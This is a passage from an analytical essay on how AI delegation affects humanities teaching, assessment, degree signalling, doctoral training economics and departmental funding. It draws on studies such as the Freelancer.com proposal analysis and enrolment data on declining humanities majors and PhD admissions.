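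Whether such savings become time for reading depends on the university. *Unmanageable Workloads Push Faculty Toward AI Use* (Whitford, 2026) reports on an April AAUP survey of more than 200 teachers. Several used AI because they had lost their assistants, graders and administrative staff. One said that librarians had been told to use it to make up for understaffing that would become permanent. Britt Paris, who chairs the AAUP committee behind the report, calls AI a "tool of austerity" for many professors. The sample was small and doesn't represent all AAUP members. But if a university fills the time Guldi saves with another course, she will have no more time to read than before.

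### Can supervised tests replace learning to write at length?

A supervised essay can show that a student knows the subject and can argue in clear prose, but three hours is too short to show whether she can find a question, read for weeks, discover that her plan doesn't work and start again.

A bigger difficulty is that an exam gives students little practice. It measures what they learned beforehand, and the hope is that the prospect of an exam will make them do the work. In the Chinese school records, many pupils outsourced their homework even though they faced exams. University students are older and have chosen their subject, so they may behave better. But a department that moves most of its marks to exams could end up accurately measuring students who write less well than before. The MIT committee adds that heavy weight on quick tests gives students less reason to put effort into long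 work, and gives them the impression that speed matters more than care.

Departments could supervise the writing of long essays. Several MIT instructors asked for rooms where students can complete extended assignments, either without computers or with ones that can't access AI. Suppose a 4,000-word essay takes ten two-hour sessions to write. With one supervisor for every 30 students, a class of 60 would need 40 hours of supervision, less than the oral exams would take. Students could rewrite, consult their books and ask for help. They could still arrive with an outline and quotations that an agent had prepared at home, so the sessions would do more to ensure that students do their own writing than their own reading. They would also exclude anyone who can't come to campus.

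Universities could also let students use AI only after they can do the work themselves. The American Historical Association gives the example of close reading. A student who gets a fluent analysis from AI before she has learned to read closely skips the effort that was supposed to change how she thinks. First-year seminars could be small, supervised and mostly AI-free, with more freedom later. This would make good use of scarce staff time, but it assumes that students will keep the skill through several years of delegating work to AI, and no study has followed humanities students long enough to find out.

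Some departments have kept the long paper. In October 2025 the University of Puget Sound held a meeting on whether the big research paper was dead. The AHA (2026) published an account by the historian who spoke for the history department, which still expects every history major to write a senior thesis. A thesis is easier to justify than a first-year essay because the student works on it for months, and a teacher who talks to her regularly will notice if she can't explain a chapter.

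Students would still do most long writing unsupervised, so it would depend on their wanting to do it. In *I Think It's Bad for My Brain* (Cogut Institute for the Humanities, 2026), two Brown University undergraduates explain why they largely avoid AI, though one of them, Chelsea Long, describes herself as unusual. In a thought experiment, the MIT committee reasoned that many of the incentives to cheat would disappear without grades. A department could try a milder version by leaving the long essay unmarked and grading a conversation about it. MIT students said they were most tempted to hand work to AI when they feared missing a deadline, so replacing four short essays with one long one, due at a quiet time of year, might lead to more unaided writing than a stricter rule on AI would.

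## Degrees, doctoral training and the funding of humanities departments

A department can replace four short essays with one long unmarked one only if somebody pays its staff to read it. Universities provide several services together, and fees, gifts and government money pay for all of them. Universal delegation would probably affect each service differently:

| Service | Who mostly pays | Likely effect of universal delegation |
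|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Students | Explanations become almost free, but supervised practice and a teacher's attention don't |
| Certifying what students can do | Students, because employers value the degree | Unsupervised work proves less, so the degree is worth less unless tests change |
| Research | The university | Searching and transcribing get cheaper, inside universities and outside them |
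| Training successors | The university, and doctoral students through their teaching | The routine work that students do in return loses value |
| Keeping libraries | The university | Agents need the sources, but the people who use the agents may never visit or support a library |

The services depend on one another for money. In *Building the Future of Arts & Humanities at UChicago* (2025), Deborah Nelson, the dean of arts and humanities at the University of Chicago, says that her division's doctoral students pay no tuition, that undergraduate tuition doesn't cover its costs, and that it attracts few outside grants. The university makes up the difference. If fewer undergraduates thought a degree worth paying for, there would be less money for research and libraries too, even if demand for those stayed the same.

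### Two applicants for one job

Certification is the most exposed of these services because it relies on writing as a signal of ability. Suppose a museum needs a summer assistant. An able assistant's work would be worth £5,000 to the museum and a weaker one's £3,000. Ruth knows the museum's period well and can write a letter about its collection in two hours. Tom would need ten hours because he would have to look everything up. Each will spend up to six hours on the application, so Ruth writes about the collection and Tom sends a standard letter. The museum can tell from the letters that Ruth is the abler candidate, and would pay her up to £5,000.

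The letter works as a signal because it is harder for Tom to write than for Ruth. With an agent, either of them can write it in five minutes. The museum receives two equally good letters, expects £4,000 worth of work from either applicant, and offers no more than that. If Ruth has another offer of £4,500, she takes it and the museum hires Tom.

### What happened on Freelancer.com

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. They used the platform's records of about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. Each application included a price and a short written proposal.

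The economists had a language model score the proposals from 0 to 18. The score depended mostly on whether the proposal addressed the particular job, for instance by showing that the worker understood the task. They set that part of the score to zero if the worker had copied the text from another application. They measured effort by the time from a worker's first click on the job to applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

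On one job platform before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on their proposals tailored them more closely, and those who put in more effort were more likely to complete the job with a top rating. Employers rewarded tailoring, and a proposal one standard deviation better raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. After March 2024, the same improvement was worth only about $15. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less time, and a good proposal no longer predicted that the job would be done well. The average number of applications per job had also risen from 29 to 63.

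Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and used it to simulate hiring with proposals that carried no information. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19 per cent less often, the least able fifth were hired 14 per cent more often, and average wages fell by 5 per cent. Able workers were hired less partly because they tended to charge more, as Ruth does, and employers who couldn't recognise ability chose by price. Work histories and ratings did little to help employers identify able workers, because ability varied almost as much among workers with similar records as among all workers.

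The simulation describes an extreme case. Employers still paid something for tailored proposals in 2024, so the real loss up to then was probably smaller. "Ability" in the model means how easily someone can write a careful proposal, which is related to programming skill but isn't the same thing.

Other studies of applications suggest that the damage varies. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that AI improved weaker applicants' cover letters most, but mainly in standard passages that recruiters give little weight, so it did not win them more interviews. Recruiters who learned about the use of AI valued good human-written letters more. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows that applicants' access to AI can increase or decrease evaluators' mistakes.

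### What a degree tells an employer

A degree gives employers much more evidence than a ninety-second proposal, because it takes years and combines dozens of marks, which evens out lucky and unlucky days. But averaging thirty essay marks doesn't help an employer if the same agent wrote all thirty essays.

If grades become a less reliable guide to ability, employers will look for other evidence. They may rely more on the university's name, as journal editors may when judging authors. That would reward students for what they had achieved by 18, and the admissions essays that selective universities use could become less reliable for the same reason as grades. Employers may also set their own tests or hire people for short trials, as Galdin and Silbert suggest. Badly paid trials would favour students whose parents can support them.

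Employers may not press universities to make degrees a reliable signal of ability again. In the simulation, employers lost almost nothing, because lower wages made up for less able workers. Able workers bore most of the loss, so the students who would do well in supervised assessment have the most to gain from it.

Degrees also have value because students learn things, and the more employers hire graduates for what they have learned, the less the certificate matters. If universities only certified students, an employer could replace three years of seminars with a supervised exam. To justify its fees, a humanities department therefore has to be able to show that its students read and write better at the end of the degree than at the beginning. The Freelancer.com study gives no evidence on that, because nobody was teaching the workers.

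### Paying for training with routine work

Doctoral students do routine work for others in exchange for some of their training. Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, study this kind of exchange between a novice and an expert. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo explains that the novice has no money to pay for training and can't reliably promise to pay later, so she does menial work instead, and the expert spreads out the training to get more of that work. Now that AI does this work almost for free, he says, "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing".

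Garicano and Rayo's main result is a threshold, and a simplified case shows where it comes from. Suppose a trained historian produces one unit of work a year. A trainee works unpaid and values income a year away at a rate *r* less than income now. If she learns too much too early, she will leave and use it elsewhere. With *t* years of training left, she will therefore stay only if what she can already produce is no more than

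e^(−rt)

where e is Euler's number, about 2.718. The expert teaches her up to this limit, because she is more useful the more she knows. Over a training period of *T* years, her work is worth

T · e^(−rT)

to the expert at the start. This is greatest when *T* is 1/*r*. If *r* is 20 per cent, training lasts five years, and the trainee begins with 1/e, or 37 per cent, of a trained historian's output.

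Now suppose that AI can do work up to a certain level for nothing, so the trainee is useful only above that level. The expert has to teach her that much at the outset and can sell her only the rest:

| AI's level, as a share of a trained historian's output | Length of training | Value to the expert, in years of a trained historian's output |
|---|---|---|
| 37% or less | 5.0 years | 1.84 |
| 50% | 3.5 years | 1.73 |
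| 80% | 1.1 years | 0.89 |
| 90% | 0.5 years | 0.47 |

Teaching takes the expert's time, so at some point in this table she will stop taking trainees. AI can also make trained people more productive. If it doubled a trained historian's output, an AI that used to produce 50 per cent as much as the historian would produce only 25 per cent as much. Training would last five years again and be worth twice as much to the expert as before AI. Garicano and Rayo prove that training stays at least as profitable as it was before AI if a fully trained person produces more than e (about 2.72) times as much as a novice who can only just outperform AI.

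AI is already good at the work of research assistants in the humanities. That work typically includes transcribing, indexing and compiling bibliographies, and Gemini transcribed most of the German patent pages better than the assistants did. Demand for teaching assistants could rise or fall. Universities will need fewer if they let AI mark essays, but more, as the MIT committee expected, if they switch to oral exams and regular meetings.

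The model fits a humanities doctorate only loosely, though. A supervisor seldom profits from a student's thesis, and the university usually pays the student a stipend. The University of Chicago subsidises its doctoral students heavily, so their work has not been covering the cost of their training. Compared with a law firm's trainees, who depend on the market value of reviewing contracts, such students depend less on the market value of their marking and more on the university's budget.

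### Who learns from whom

Even if AI removed no junior jobs, it could change which experts juniors learn from. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models this with two generations at a time. Experts have tacit knowledge, or skills they can't fully put into words, and novices pick it up by working beside them. In the model, each novice ends up exactly as skilled as her mentor.

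Suppose a leading historian with a skill of 100 has four assistants. Agents take over half of the assistants' work, so she keeps two, and the other two go to a historian with a skill of 60 who could not attract assistants before. Output rises at once because both historians now have projects under way, and nobody has lost a job. But assistants acquire the skill of the historian they work for, so the next generation has two historians with a skill of 100 and two with 60, instead of four with 100. They pass these skills on in turn, so growth slows.

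Ide argues that the two displaced assistants can't borrow money to pay for a place with the better historian, as they would in a perfect market, because a lender cannot repossess what someone has learned. The result reverses if agents save the leading historian so much time that she can run twice as many projects and take on four assistants again. New kinds of work for juniors, such as checking agents' transcriptions against the originals, would also speed growth.

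Ide finds little direct evidence so far that technology moves juniors between mentors in this way. The assumption that novices become copies of their mentors is also especially doubtful in the humanities, where students often build their reputations by disagreeing with their teachers. The model applies best to craft skills such as reading difficult scripts, which few people can teach.

### Fellowships or API credits

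A more direct threat is that universities might replace expensive doctoral fellowships with "far cheaper API credits", which are payments for using AI companies' models. Trotta (2026), a cosmologist, gave this warning in February in *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia*. He quotes a colleague who can now do in a day what used to take three months. If students no longer learned to reason for themselves, they would be unable to supervise the agents.

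Trotta offers this as a possibility and gives no example of a university doing it. His evidence that AI weakens thinking includes the EEG study of essay writers, which is too small and unclear to support much. His argument also fits cosmology better than the humanities. A research grant in the sciences often pays for a student to analyse data, and the supervisor could spend the same money on agents. Humanities students mostly research their own subjects, so cutting a fellowship leaves no analysis for an agent to take over. It does leave undergraduates without a teaching assistant, as faculty at Georgetown University warned when the university cut doctoral places, according to its student newspaper, The Hoya.

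### Fewer students, for older reasons

The number of students majoring in the humanities in the United States fell by 28 per cent, from 556,369 in autumn 2015 to 398,589 in autumn 2025. Their share of all bachelor's students fell from 6.6 to 4.8 per cent. These figures come from Townsend's *Enrollment Data Signal More Humanities Degree Declines Ahead*, an analysis for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. English went from 144,370 majors to 92,329, and religion lost half its students. The number of engineering and computer science majors grew by 32 per cent.

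Colleges awarded 164,847 humanities degrees in 2025, the fewest since 1991 and nearly a third below the peak in 2012, Higher Ed Dive reports. A narrower group that includes English, history, languages and philosophy accounted for 17.2 per cent of all degrees in 1967 and 3.4 per cent in 2025.

Most of this decline happened before ChatGPT. The number of majors fell by just under 2 per cent a year from 2016 to 2019, by 6.2 per cent in autumn 2020, and then by an average of 3.8 per cent a year. The decline sped up with the pandemic, two years before ChatGPT's release. Townsend's research points to worries about jobs, high-stakes school tests in humanities subjects, and falling interest in becoming a teacher. The trend extends beyond the United States. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences found that the humanities' average share of bachelor's degrees in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries,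 fell from 5.7 to 5.4 per cent between 2015 and 2018.

AI could still be adding to the decline, since students who expect it to do the writing people are now paid for may worry more about jobs. The figures can't show whether it is. Philosophy grew in 2024 and 2025 and is back at its 2015 level, while cultural, ethnic and gender studies fell sharply after 2023. A general fear of AI would not explain why they moved in opposite directions.

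### Fewer doctoral places, for budget reasons

Doctoral numbers have fallen further. Sanchez (2026), in *New Data Shows Steep Decline in Humanities Ph.D.s in Last Decade*, reports a 49 per cent drop in humanities dissertations since 2015, compared with 4.5 per cent in the social sciences. The figures come from the American Academy of Sciences and Letters, which is much newer than the similarly named academy above and has links to a conservative think tank. The newer academy presents the fall as a crisis and finds that dissertations now focus less on beauty and more on power and identity. Since a humanities doctorate often takes seven years or more, most people who finished in 2025 started before ChatGPT existed.

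Recent cuts in admissions will reduce the numbers again. The universities' reasons come from Nelson's account of Chicago, Gerstein (2026), in *FAS to Restore Ph.D. Admissions to 80 Percent of Historical Levels*, on Harvard, The Brown Daily Herald's *PhD admissions paused in at least six humanities, social science departments* (2025), The Hoya on Georgetown, and The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Temple University Pauses Admissions to Its Doctoral Program in African American Studies* (2026):

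| University | Doctoral admissions | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard | Cut by about half, now back to 80% of the usual level | The government froze $2.7 billion of funding |
| Chicago | One-year pause in most arts and humanities programmes | Uncertain finances and a review of doctoral training |
| Brown | Pause in at least six departments | University-wide budget cuts |
| Georgetown | Cuts for autumn 2026 and 2027 | Budget constraints and federal cuts |
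| Temple | One-year pause in nine programmes | Students take seven to ten years to finish |

None of these reasons involves AI. At Chicago, some alumni suspected otherwise, and Axios' *UChicago cuts jobs, pauses humanities PhD admissions* (2025) quotes Nelson's reply that "we're not replacing instructors with ChatGPT". Her denial is credible mainly because the university had a financial motive, a deficit of $288 million in the previous year. Harvard's partial restoration of places also suggests that money was the reason, since it followed a campaign that raised $100 million for fellowships, and agents had not become less capable in the meantime.

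The cuts could still make the effects of delegation worse. The departments affected by Brown's pause include Classics and Egyptology and Assyriology, where few people can read the sources, so few could catch an agent's mistakes. If universities with large faculties offer fewer places, students may also go to departments with fewer specialists or leave the field. In Ide's model, automation causes this kind of loss, but a budget cut can cause it too.

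Closures are harder to count than students, because a college can stop offering a degree and move its teachers into a merged department. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Spring 2025 Bulletin* (2025) describes a national survey of more than two thousand department chairs that found serious difficulties but many resilient departments. A programme that pauses admissions for one year can recover, but if it admitted nobody for several years, it would run short of students for its seminars and administrators would have an easier case for closing it.

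### Competing forecasts

Carden and Freeman edited *AI and the Future of Universities*, a 2025 collection of essays for the Higher Education Policy Institute. The contributors disagree most about how fast universities should change. Janice Kay and Derfel Owen want them to take risks and move quickly. Kate Borthwick expects the future to stay uncertain and wants carefully considered changes, partly because the right use of AI in history will look very different from the right use in computer science.

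Ant Bagshaw thinks AI can draft reports and interpret regulations, which would mean fewer administrative jobs but free resources for better ones. Those savings would help a history department only if the university gave it some of them, and several American professors have instead lost assistants and now use AI to cover for them. Rose Luckin argues that people will need to become more intelligent, and that universities should assess abilities such as understanding one's own thinking. She may be right about what people need, but that doesn't ensure that students or governments will pay for it.

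The collection is a set of opinions, without estimates of enrolment or cost. Two of its authors also have a commercial interest in the technology. Vinton Cerf is a vice-president of Google, and Sudheer Parwana leads the consultancy PwC's alliance with OpenAI. (ChatGPT wrote the last essay, on research, and the foreword invites readers to compare it with the others.)

### Could cheap text raise the demand for humanities graduates?

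When one part of a job gets cheaper, people often want more of the whole job, including the parts that are still expensive. Suppose a museum's catalogue entry takes four hours to draft and one hour for an expert to check. If agents do the drafting, each entry needs one hour of human work instead of five. The museum will then employ more people only if it publishes more than five times as many entries. A museum with a large uncatalogued collection might do that. But the remaining hour requires an expert, so the museum could need more scholars and still have no job for a recent graduate.

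Rayo is more optimistic about graduates. He thinks universities should teach general principles from several disciplines, because people who know them can direct AI and judge its output. Employers have little reason to pay for this teaching because, as Garicano explains in *The AI Becker problem*, an essay on Silicon Continent, rivals could hire away the people they train. Law firms paid for training by charging clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. If AI reviews the contracts, a firm has less reason to hire a history graduate and teach her law, so more of the training would fall to universities.

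Rising demand is clearest in philosophy. *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree* (Palmer, 2026) describes a growing market for specialists in the philosophy of AI, in what may be the bleakest job market ever for other humanities scholars. The London School of Economics has received $5.3 million for a group that will work mainly on the effects of advanced AI (Weinberg, 2026, *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives*). AI companies are hiring philosophers too (Mohammad, Detrow and Yu, 2026, *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models*). These jobs go to a handful of people and exist because AI raises philosophical questions, so they are little evidence of what happens to an English graduate who would have written reports for a charity.

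The early evidence is discouraging for graduates in general. Ide cites several studies in which young workers' employment has weakened relative to older workers' in the occupations most exposed to AI. Those studies compare ages and occupations, so they don't show whether humanities graduates are doing better or worse than others. A better study would take graduates in the same subject from similar universities and compare how many employers hire and keep from departments that kept unsupervised essays and from departments that moved to supervised work.
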